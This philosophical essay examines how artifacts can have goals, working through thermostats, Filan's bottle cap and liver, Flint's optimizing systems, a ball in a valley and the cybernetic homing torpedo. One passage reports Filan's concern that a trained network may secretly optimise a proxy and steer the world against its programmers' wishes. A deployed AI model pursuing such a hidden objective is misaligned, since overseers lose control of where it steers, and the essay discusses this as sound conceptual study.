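# Goal-Directedness in Artifacts and How It Depends on the Environment

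## What it means to say that an artifact has a goal

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a thing's behaviour to move towards an end state and to correct for disturbances on the way, though theories differ on what else it requires. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed. Many people would say that a homing missile is too, which raises the question of whether an artifact can have a goal at all. This question belongs to teleology, the explanation of a thing or its behaviour by an end, goal or purpose. Teleology goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle. Machines became central to it in the 1940s, when the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, argued that some self-correcting devices behave much as animals do.

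Tugby argues in *Teleology* that explaining something by its goal doesn't require the future to cause the present. The argument is a response to a long-standing complaint that teleology does require this, so that a torpedo's future explosion would have to steer it. A knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, and a cut that never happens can't cause the knife to have that function.

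People say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, that a torpedo seeks the ship, and that a lid keeps the water in. Each statement credits an artifact with bringing about an end, but the three may describe quite different facts.

### Purpose, function and goal

Someone who says that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees may only mean that the householder wants that and bought the thermostat to get it. The statement is then about the designer's purpose, which is what the maker or user wants the artifact for. Almost every artifact has a purpose in this sense, and it tells us little about how the artifact behaves. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, gives the example of a clock. Its makers have a purpose for it, but its hands do not move towards any final position. A gun also serves definite purposes,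 yet anyone can fire it at random. A roulette wheel is built specifically so that its behaviour will have no aim.

"The lid keeps the water in" reads more naturally as a statement of function, which is what a thing contributes to some larger system or activity. Coat pegs and fridge magnets have functions when people use them to pursue their own goals, but Tugby considers them too simple to show goal-directed behaviour themselves. Parts of machines also have functions. Many thermostats contain a bimetallic strip that bends as it warms. The strip's function is to gauge the temperature, but this doesn't settle whether the whole thermostat has a goal.

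Functions need not match anyone's design. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a soldier's pocketbook stops a bullet. The book performs a protective function on that occasion that its makers never intended, although few people would call stopping bullets *the* function of the book. Functions and goals also differ in what kinds of thing can have them. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal the antlers have. Goals belong to behaviours and processes, or to the whole organism.

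"The torpedo seeks the ship" seems to make the strongest claim of the three: that the torpedo itself has a goal, an end its own behaviour tends towards, whatever anyone wants of it. Philosophers similarly distinguish derived intentionality, the meaning or aims a thing gets from its makers and users, from original intentionality, which it has in its own right. If artifacts can have goals of their own, those goals can differ from the designer's purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener made this point in a second paper in 1950. In Tugby's version of their example, a complex weapon ends up flexibly and persistently pursuing targets that its designers never intended.

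A goal can also differ from a function. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he accepts Wright's main point that behaviour can track one thing and be useful because of another that usually accompanies it.

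### Persistence and plasticity

To judge whether an artifact has a goal of its own, an observer has to watch it work in an environment. The environment is everything outside the boundary drawn around the artifact, including whatever the artifact senses and acts on. For a thermostat on a wall, this includes the air in the room and, more remotely, the weather. A perturbation is a change imposed on the artifact or its environment while the artifact is working, such as opening a window on a cold day.

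Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, credit the two classic marks of goal-directed behaviour to Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote *Analytical Biology* (1950), and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. The first is persistence, or returning to a course towards the end state after being pushed off it. If an open window cools a room to 17 degrees, the heating comes on and brings it back to 20. The second is plasticity, or reaching the end state from many different starting points. A house at 5 degrees after a winter holiday and a house at 15 degrees after a cold night both end up at 20. Sea turtles show both when they return to the beach where they hatched, because they can track the earth's magnetic field from wherever they start and however far they drift.

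Nagel gave the idea a more exact form, which Tugby reconstructs. It concerns a system S in an environment E, and a state G that S can be in. The states of S's parts at a given moment make up its overall state. Nagel called a change in one part a "primary variation" if it would take S out of G when all the other parts stayed as they were. S is "directively organized" towards G if, after such a change, the parts adjust so that S is still in G at some later time, or at least heading there. Adding a variable for the state of E extends the definition to changes in the environment.

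Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the standard example, which comes from physiology. The blood of mammals is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, the share of water starts to rise or fall, and the kidneys and muscles change their rates by the amount and in the direction needed to bring it back. Here G is the 90 per cent level, and the working parts are the kidneys and the muscles.

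No system can cope with every primary variation. A heating system may make up for an open window but not for a missing wall. Nagel therefore allowed that directive organisation comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of changes a system can absorb. The definition doesn't set a minimum range for using the word "goal", and any exact threshold would look arbitrary.

### Three families of answer

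Even a full record of a torpedo's persistence and plasticity would not settle what kind of statement "the torpedo seeks the ship" is. Okasha asks whether goal statements in biology report objective facts, express an anthropomorphic bias that science should drop, or serve as a heuristic, a way of thinking that helps even if it isn't literally true. The same question applies to artifacts. Okasha gives reasons to take the sceptical options seriously. The things that theorists have classed as goal-directed range from the growth of an embryo to the operation of an engine, and understanding how one of them works tells us nothing about how the others do. Psychological studies also suggest that people are prone from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Theories of goals fall roughly into three families, which differ over where to look for the facts about goals, if there are any.

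One family of accounts treats a goal as a pattern of behaviour or control. A thermostat has the goal of a 20-degree room if it holds the room at that temperature through a range of disturbances. Many versions also require a particular mechanism, most often negative feedback, in which the correction depends on the remaining distance from the goal. This approach applies the same test to animals and machines, doesn't require a mind, and makes goals a matter of fact. It has more trouble with failure. A homing missile that chases a decoy never reaches its target, yet, as Tugby notes, it still seems correct to say that its goal was to destroy the target. It is unclear what in the missile's actual behaviour makes that so. Some defenders appeal to what the missile would have done in other circumstances. Others add an inner representation of the goal, and the philosopher Frederick Adams suggested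 that the position of a thermostat's dial could be one. Okasha considers inner representation the most promising candidate for an objective account of goal-directedness, but doubts that it would cover every process biologists have called goal-directed.

Another family of theories relies mainly on history. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Wright meant this to cover artifacts as well as organisms. People keep making chairs, for example, because chairs are comfortable to sit on. The philosopher Ruth Millikan likewise defines a thing's "proper function" by its history rather than by its present properties or dispositions, and extends the definition to words, customs and artifacts. On both accounts, a thermostat with a burnt-out switch still has the function of regulating temperature, which is why it counts as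 faulty and not merely as inert. However, these are primarily theories of function, and it is a further claim that what an artifact's makers selected it to do is also the artifact's own goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener's wayward weapon is a difficulty for that claim. The theories also imply that two physically identical devices could differ in function because only one of them has the right past, which some philosophers find hard to accept and others embrace.

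On the remaining family of theories, an artifact has a goal in so far as it is useful for an observer to attribute one to it. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. As Okasha presents the view, the only question is whether the stance helps, and it is a mistake to ask whether behaviour *really* stems from beliefs and desires. Okasha also sketches a more deflationary possibility, that a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis have nothing in common except our reaction to them. Bedau objects that if goals depended on human interest, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were humans, and undiscovered organisms would have no goals because nobody cares about them. Bedau also points out that a person might care a great deal whether a marble rolls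 back to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal. These objections apply most directly to theories on which interest is enough. They seem to have less force against Dennett, since caring about a marble does not make attributing desires to it any more useful for predicting where it will roll.

### Four questions for each case

The three families often agree about an ordinary thermostat in an ordinary room, but they disagree about unusual devices and surroundings. Four questions help identify where they differ.

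1. Where is the line between the artifact and its environment?
2. Which end state is the goal, and what picks it out?
3. What happens when the surroundings change?
4. What does talk of goals predict that a mechanical description does not?

An artifact's behaviour can't be described until someone has drawn a line between the artifact and its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues began with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and defined its output as the changes it produces in those surroundings, and its input as the outside events that modify it. If the line moves, the inputs and outputs change. James Watt's governor for the steam engine, for example, has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. The engine and governor together hold a steady speed. If the governor is disconnected, as Nagel observed, any spread of the arms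 is compatible with any speed of the engine, so neither part regulates anything alone. Babcock and McShea go further and argue that direction always comes from outside the thing that has the goal. A turtle needs its brain to reach the beach, but on their account the magnetic field is its only source of information about the way there.

Picking out the goal is difficult because any process has many regular results. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees also holds its own metal strip at a certain bend and keeps the pipes from freezing. Okasha remarks that singling out one effect in a causal chain as *the* function is partly conventional, and suspects that the same is true of *the* goal. The goal is even harder to identify when the behaviour fails. Tugby describes a baby who cries at night while both parents sleep through it. The crying alone is consistent with wanting milk, play or a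 cuddle. A theory of goals has to specify what determines the goal, whether that is the maker's intention, a history of selection, something inside the system, or what the system would have done in different circumstances.

Changing the surroundings can separate results that normally occur together. Wright suggested testing the plankton with artificial lights, which break the usual link between brightness and whatever makes the movement useful. But such experiments need interpretation. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line. Babcock and McShea describe an experiment in which researchers blocked the beetles' view of the sky with small shields fixed to their heads, and the beetles lost their way. One could say that the beetles still had the goal of getting away and had lost only the means, but an observer who knew only their new paths would have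 little reason to say so. Tugby argues that whether a change outside a system could alter the goal itself depends on whether some of a thing's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings, and sees no obvious reason why they could not.

Attributing a goal to a device can let an observer who knows nothing of its insides predict where it will end up after a disturbance nobody has tried before. A mechanical description can also explain a good deal of what a device does. In a thermostat, for example, the strip bends, a contact closes and the boiler fires. Nagel thought that explanations by goals and explanations by mechanism differ mainly in emphasis, the first referring to the end state and the second to the conditions that produced the process. If so, talk of goals is convenient but in principle dispensable. It can also lead to wrong predictions. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach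 their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to survey the ground before setting out. According to experiments that Okasha cites, they do not plan, but steer at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view. Someone who assumed that a spider had a plan would predict its route correctly in most places, but would probably go wrong wherever the lines led away from the prey.

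## The bottle cap and the ball in a valley

A screw-on lid is a very simple artifact. It senses nothing, and once tightened it keeps doing the same thing. Yet if optimisation is defined as pushing some quantity towards high values, which is a natural definition, the lid is an optimiser. Because this definition misclassifies such a simple object, it is unlikely to be much help with a more complex one, such as a torpedo.

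The example comes from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Filan worried that programmers might train a neural network by selecting for high reward and end up with a network that does some optimising of its own, towards a measure that had correlated with the reward until then. Once deployed, the network might steer the world somewhere the programmers never wanted. Filan therefore wanted a definition of optimisation that someone could check against a program's source code.

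### Lids and livers

Filan argues against a definition on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or were doing some other random thing. Filan finds versions of this definition in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld, who both write about AI.

For the lid, the quantity can be the amount of water left in the bottle after a month on a kitchen shelf. With the lid on, nearly all the water remains. If someone removes the lid, loosens it or drills a hole in it, some of the water evaporates, and sooner or later someone knocks the bottle over and spills the rest. Because the lid keeps much more water in the bottle, it would count as optimising the amount of water. Filan rejects this conclusion because the lid is a rigid object, and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep the water in.

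Filan admits that the example isn't very compelling against Yudkowsky's version, which excludes the lid because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "an optimiser". But this criterion could also exclude systems that optimise badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and presumably those should still count as optimisers.

That reply does not work for the liver, because the liver has no short description. Here the quantity is the balance of Filan's bank account. Without a liver, or with one that behaved at random, Filan would die and earn nothing. The liver even seems nearly perfect at raising the balance, since it is hard to think of anything it could do, given how the rest of the body works, that would make its owner much richer. So the liver passes the test well, but nobody thinks that livers are trying to make money. It is more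 accurate to say that they clear toxins, synthesise proteins and make chemicals for digestion, even though this predicts the liver's behaviour less precisely.

Livers and bank balances go together because evolution produced livers while selecting for organisms that reproduce, and people need to digest food to stay alive and earn a salary. One commenter suggested keeping the definition but using it only to identify things that are "downstream from an optimizer". Filan saw promise in this, but pointed out that natural selection would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter added that the link has to be causal, which rules out this case because nobody's plans for a hotel chain caused natural selection. Still, the repaired definition only describes where a thing came from, and a chessboard comes from an optimiser just as a chess program does, even though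 the chessboard doesn't look for good moves.

Filan concludes that a better definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm that a physical system carries out. A programmer can recognise gradient ascent, a standard method of searching for a function's maximum, as an optimisation algorithm without running it, because each step improves the objective a little. In a later review of the post, Filan still held that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but knew of no definition that met the requirement.

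### The cap that fights back

Stuart Armstrong replied by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has arms and the means to manufacture things. This cap does seem to be an optimiser, and no human could expect to get it off. It would stay on in every circumstance where an ordinary cap does, and in many more. On Armstrong's view, a genuine optimiser differs from an ordinary cap because it accomplishes its role in a wider range of environments, including ones that work against it.

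An observer would see no difference between the two caps if they sat on a shelf for a month, but they would respond differently if somebody took pliers to them. The criterion also seems to give the right result for the liver, which does nothing to restore its owner's income after a job loss.

It is less clear how to count environments. A steel lid welded to a steel flask would stay on through fires, floods and most attempts to pull it off by hand. That is a far wider range of environments than a plastic lid could withstand, but it does not make the steel lid more of an optimiser. Perhaps hostile environments should count for more, because an opponent can keep trying methods that the lid's designer never thought of, but Armstrong's comment gives no rule for how much more. The criterion also would not satisfy Filan, who wanted to recognise an optimiser before switching it on, because the most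 direct way to find out how a system responds to attack is to run it and attack it.

### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) considers the whole system of cap, bottle and water instead of whether the cap is an optimiser. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move into a small *target configuration set* from any point in a larger *basin of attraction*, and keeps this tendency despite perturbations. Both sets belong to the *configuration space*, which is the set of all arrangements the system could be in. Unlike Yudkowsky's test, which measures how improbable the final arrangement is, Flint's depends on whether the system still reaches the target set when someone interferes.

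One of Flint's examples is a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the crew will rebuild them the next day, so the chamber still ends up with a house in it. Billiard balls bouncing around a table fail the test, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because a small push puts it into a slightly different orbit and nothing brings it back.

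The capped bottle also fails. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, much as a rock goes on being a rock, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. With an ordinary lid, a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back in, so expanding the basin to include every position in the kitchen wouldn't help.

Flint declines to say whether the liver itself is doing the optimizing. A person trying to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This neatly avoids the problem, but if questions about parts have no answer in general, then "does the torpedo itself have a goal?" may have none either, since a torpedo is only part of a system that also includes the sea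 and the ship.

Flint softens this by allowing that systems differ in how cleanly they divide, which is one of three measures in the essay:

- *Robustness* is the number of ways in which someone can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large the disturbances can be. A self-driving car can cope with being moved to another street, but probably not with changes to critical parts of its computer's memory.
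- *Duality* is the extent to which one can separate the thing doing the optimising from the thing it works on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. A tree growing to its full height is not, because no part of the tree does the growing to the rest.
- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as capable. Changing a few memory cells can send the vase to another table. To get a tree to grow leaves of another shape, one would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once.

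### Interfering with a square root

Flint's first worked example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It uses the function f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. The program starts with an estimate of 1. At each step it moves the estimate downhill by calculating the slope, 4x(x² − 2), multiplying it by 0.001 and subtracting the result from the estimate. When x is 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. The program stops when the slope is practically zero.

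Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 after 100 steps. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next step lowers the estimate to 2.916, and it keeps falling.

| Step | Left alone | Overwritten at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| 100 | 1.291 | 3.000 |
| 101 | 1.292 | 2.916 |
| 102 | 1.294 | 2.840 |
| 200 | 1.387 | 1.536 |
| 600 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

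Most programs crash or give a wrong answer when someone changes a central variable halfway through. This one takes a different path to the same answer, because it calculates each correction from the current estimate, without any record of where the estimate was heading before the change.

The basin is smaller than the essay suggests. With this step size, the estimates that reliably lead to the positive root run from just above 0 to a little under 16, whereas Flint puts every number the computer can represent inside the basin. An estimate overwritten with −1 ends up at −√2, which is also a low point of the function. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and reports 0 as the answer. At 30 the slope is so steep that the next estimate is about −78, and later estimates are even farther from zero. The program is still an optimizing system, since the definition only requires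 a basin larger than the target. But a single successful recovery, such as the one from 3, is little evidence of how far the basin extends.

### A ball, a barrier and a robot

A ball in a valley does much the same thing without a program. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone picks it up partway and puts it down elsewhere in the valley. Flint accepts that the ball and valley together form an optimizing system, though a weak one. The system tolerates changes to the ball's position and speed but not many others, and a cube in place of the ball would stay where it was.

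If somebody builds a low wall across the slope, the ball rolls down to the wall and gravity holds it there. If the valley also contains an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the wall and let it roll on. With the robot, the system has the same starting positions and target but can deal with more kinds of obstacle. Flint infers that systems differ by degrees of robustness, with no sharp line between those that optimise and those that don't. This is in effect Armstrong's criterion applied to whole systems.

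The robot also adds weaknesses, since flipping one bit in its memory might disable it, while it is hard to stop a ball from rolling downhill by making a microscopic change to the valley. Changing the sign of a key calculation could instead make the robot carry the ball to the highest point it can find. Flint suggests that this second kind of change may point towards the idea of an agent. The robot can be just as effective at reaching a different place, whereas a ball on its own can only fail to reach the bottom.

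### Keeping pendulums out

Many people would say it is a mistake to count the ball as goal-directed. A ball in a valley passes the two classic tests for goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity, but so does a pendulum that swings back to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau calls the task of excluding such things the equilibrium problem. Nagel took it seriously because almost every process that settles down would otherwise count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that broken devices would be assigned the wrong goals. A heating system with a jammed valve settles at some temperature, but that temperature isn't therefore its goal.

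Nagel's solution was to add a third requirement. In Patrick Suppes's summary, from his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), the variables that control the process must be independent of each other over the normal range of their values. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure, but says its purpose is to exclude things that simply follow from physical law. The laws of mechanics fix how strongly gravity pulls a marble back when it is a given distance up the side of a bowl. But the laws of nature allow any share of water in a mammal's blood to occur with any rate of kidney activity, and the two are connected only because of how the animal's body is put together.

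Bedau replies that it is unclear which variables have to be independent, and that no answer works. If the rule is that at least two independent variables must govern the system, it excludes an ideal pendulum but includes one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length depends on the air temperature. It also includes most real pendulums, since they are subject to air resistance and other complications. Perhaps the rule should instead require two independent forces that restore the end state, like the kidneys and the muscles in the blood example. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two restoring forces, and adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the blood example, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water and not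 to each other.

Another option is to require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. This excludes all the pendulums but also nearly every system with a goal, since such systems work by matching the correction to the disturbance. Nagel therefore amended the rule to set aside any matching that the system itself brings about. A steam engine with a governor passes, because the correction stops matching the disturbance when someone disconnects the governor. But a marble in a bowl also passes, because the matching stops when someone smashes the bowl. Bedau concludes that the bowl's shape is as much a part of that system's structure as the linkage is of the engine's.

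The last proposed requirement is that the causal route from disturbance to correction must not be simple and direct. In response, Bedau imagines a pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the rubber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum still has no goal, even though the causal route is now very indirect.

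According to Bedau, the pendulum lacks value. Suppose an animal had an organ consisting of a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity, and kept its balance by keeping the body at the bottom of the cavity. Or suppose a surveyor used a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface was steady. The marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would now have a function and belong to a larger system with a goal. The physics of the marble and bowl therefore can't explain the difference. Putting them inside something more complicated isn't enough either, because a solar system can be as complicated as one likes without anything in it being good for anyone.

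Bedau treats value as necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient. The bottle cap therefore doesn't qualify just because keeping the water in is good for the person who wants a drink, since it lacks persistence. The ball in an empty valley is persistent, but its behaviour has no value. The account has more trouble with Rosenblueth and Wiener's wayward weapon. Bedau allows that it may be enough for a suitable person to have believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value, but nobody intended the weapon to hunt those targets. The account would then imply that the weapon isn't really pursuing anything, which is hard to believe of something that changes course whenever its target does.

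Nagel looked for a rule to separate goal-directed systems from others, but he was unsure that the distinction always has an objective basis. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), by Suppes, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel left the question open. Before Newton, scholars thought that everything had a natural place, and they counted falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Better physics led later scholars to stop doing so. The independence requirement also depends on current knowledge, because it is about whether *known* laws connect the variables, and Nagel accepted that it reflects the state of science. For example, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley looks aimless to us partly because we know the law it obeys.

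### Not knowing which valley

In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy suggests a different account of what the ball is missing. Kosoy also objects that Flint's definition is not new, since an optimizing system is what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. Kosoy argues that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still reach the target. Kosoy would also prefer a utility function, which scores every outcome, to a target set that the system is either in or out of.

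The main objection is that the definition omits learning. For Kosoy, an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome "without knowing in advance in which universe it was placed". Without this condition, bacteria count as optimising for infection and a warming climate counts as optimising for higher temperatures, which puts both in the same category as a machine that learns about its surroundings and acts on what it learns. Kosoy thinks the distinction matters for safety, since a pandemic and a dangerous AI system need very different responses.

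An agent must do more than succeed in many worlds, because a ball also rolls to the bottom of any smooth bowl. It must succeed in worlds that require different actions. Suppose the wall across the valley has a gap, on the left in some valleys and on the right in others. A ball gets through if it happens to start above the gap. A robot with fixed instructions to push the ball to the left succeeds in half of the valleys, and in any one of those it would look as purposeful as a better machine. A robot that looks for the gap first can succeed in all of them. To tell the two robots apart from the outside, an observer would have to move the gap. Later formal tests for agents also rely on changing the environment.

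But Kosoy's condition is about agency, and a thing might have a goal without being an agent in such a demanding sense. Even the better robot only needs to detect the gap and respond to it. Many simple artifacts can do that, and it may involve very little learning.

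## The target-seeking torpedo

A homing torpedo works much like the better robot in the valley. It detects where something is, usually by listening for a ship's engines and propellers, and acts on that information. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used the torpedo in 1943 as their example of a machine that is purposeful in itself.

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to war work. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one. The paper does not separate machines from animals and people, which Pickering credits to the thinking of Rosenblueth, a physiologist.

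### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by what an object does in its surroundings, ignoring how it works inside. They counted any change in the object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, then divided behaviour four times.

They first classified behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only exploits energy that stays in the air. A torpedo is active because it carries its own fuel or batteries. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme, which presumably excludes the ball in the valley. But the scheme also excludes a bird that soars back to its nest, so the reason for the exclusion has little to do with goals.

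"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, this is contact with the ship's hull. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that voluntary action shows the concept of purpose is needed. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses to drink, but not which muscles to contract or in what order.

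The roulette wheel, the clock and the gun all fail this test, because nothing in the way they work ties them to a particular final condition. Even the gun needs somebody to aim it, whereas a target-seeking torpedo is built to depend on its target. To make the torpedo run at random, somebody would have to disable part of it.

The third division is by feedback, meaning here that signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. The torpedo, however, keeps tracking the ship's sound until it reaches the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with this kind of feedback. An observer who can't look inside could detect the feedback by moving the target. If someone moves the frog after the strike has begun,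 the snake should hit the place where the frog was, whereas the torpedo will follow a ship that turns.

Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, since smell gives it information about space but not about time. Torpedoes can be either kind. One that always points at the noise may end up chasing the ship from behind, while one that works out the ship's course can head for a point where they will meet.

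"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" conceded that behaviour could be divided in other ways, such as into continuous and discontinuous. It used its own divisions partly because they apply to both machines and organisms, however complex the behaviour.

### How large a correction

The feedback in a torpedo is negative, meaning the correction opposes the error. Suppose the torpedo's heading is 40 degrees off the direction of the ship, and it corrects its heading at regular intervals by a fixed multiple *k* of the current error. After each correction, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. A minus sign means the torpedo now points to the other side of the ship.

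| Multiple of the error removed | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | Closes in smoothly |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 | Swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 40 | −60 | 90 | −135 | Swings wider and misses |

In the last row, the torpedo turned in the right direction every time but by the wrong amount, and after three corrections it is heading away from the ship. Any multiple between 0 and 2 eventually reduces the error to almost nothing.

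Delay can have the same effect. With up-to-date measurements, a torpedo that removes the whole error at each step would be on course after one correction. But if each correction uses the error from one step earlier, the errors run 40, 0, −40, −40, 0, 40 and then repeat, so the torpedo never settles.

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure to the symptoms of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When a patient with this damage tries to carry a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

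The patient obviously still wants to drink. The swinging torpedo may likewise still have the ship as its goal, even though it neither reaches the ship nor gets closer to it. If it does, the reason may be that the ship is the source of the signals that control its errors, which seems an adequate explanation as long as there is a ship.

### The empty sea

On the 1943 definition, a torpedo's goal is a relation between the torpedo and another object in its surroundings, not a point on a chart or a setting in its circuits. This suits a moving target, because the torpedo can have the same goal wherever the ship goes.

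But suppose the crew acted on a false report and there is no ship. The torpedo still runs, listens and turns, but there is nothing for it to reach a correlation with, and no goal to send it signals. The definition then seems to imply that its behaviour has no purpose, even if the torpedo is identical in every part to one that sank a ship yesterday. This is awkward because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes such torpedoes as "intrinsically purposeful".

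The philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed this problem in 1959 as the difficulty of the missing goal-object. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole. We would say it is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse for its behaviour to relate to.

One natural repair is to say that the torpedo has the goal of hitting a ship because it *would* approach a ship if one were there, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. However, the torpedo would also approach anything else that made the right noise, so by this test its goal is to reach a source of noise, whether or not that source is a ship. We could restrict the test to normal conditions, but it's hard to say which conditions are normal without mentioning what the designers wanted.

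Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, had already criticised the paper on other grounds. Taylor pointed out that if any change relative to the surroundings is behaviour, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it, as a moored buoy would each time a ship sailed past. Taylor also noted that the paper never defined "correlation", and took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. But a spent torpedo reaches a definite relation to the seabed, and nobody would call that its goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

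The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism together with a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they defended their main idea by imagining a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls guided it instead of a human driver.

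It makes very little difference to the man. Whichever way he dodges, the car swerves after him, so he has good reason to think he is the target. This seems to me the best argument on their side, because the man's conclusion lets him predict what the car will do next and so isn't an arbitrary choice of one result among many.

The example doesn't help as much with the empty sea, because the man is there. Suppose he left town yesterday and the car is cruising the streets at night. A human driver can still be looking for him, since people can want to find someone who has gone. After the reply objected that Taylor had no account of purpose, he gave one that relies on desires and beliefs of this kind. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him "believed" it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. Because desires and beliefs can be about things that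 are absent or don't exist, the account covers both the driver and the cat. But it gives the torpedo no purpose of its own, unless some state of its circuits counts as a desire.

### Guidance from the water

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock locate the source of the torpedo's direction in the water around it. Their field theory starts from the observation that a torpedo returns to its course after a current pushes it away, but only while it remains within the "sound field", the region filled with the ship's noise. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) distinguish mechanism from guidance. The torpedo needs its mechanism (the motor, fins and electronics) to home in on the ship, but the mechanism contains no information about where the ship is. The sound provides that information, and because it is present throughout the region, the torpedo can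 recover from an error anywhere within it.

A field here is any physical structure that is larger than the guided thing, contains it and can direct it. The term covers much more than the fields of physics. Babcock and McShea include Arctic mosquitoes, which are so numerous that caribou herds move towards places with fewer of them. A thing can also be inside a field without being guided by it. Driftwood near the ship is in the same sound field as the torpedo, but the sound does not direct it.

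Part of the case for the theory is an engineering argument. If a torpedo's designers fixed every movement of its rudder in advance, one unexpected current would make it miss, because nothing would correct its course. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, make a similar point with two watches. An old mechanical watch that falls behind stays behind until someone resets it, while a modern watch that gets the time from a phone, which gets it from a cell tower, corrects itself wherever its owner goes. The modern watch is also a difficult case for the 1943 definition, because it follows a signal and corrects its errors but, like any other clock, never reaches a final condition.

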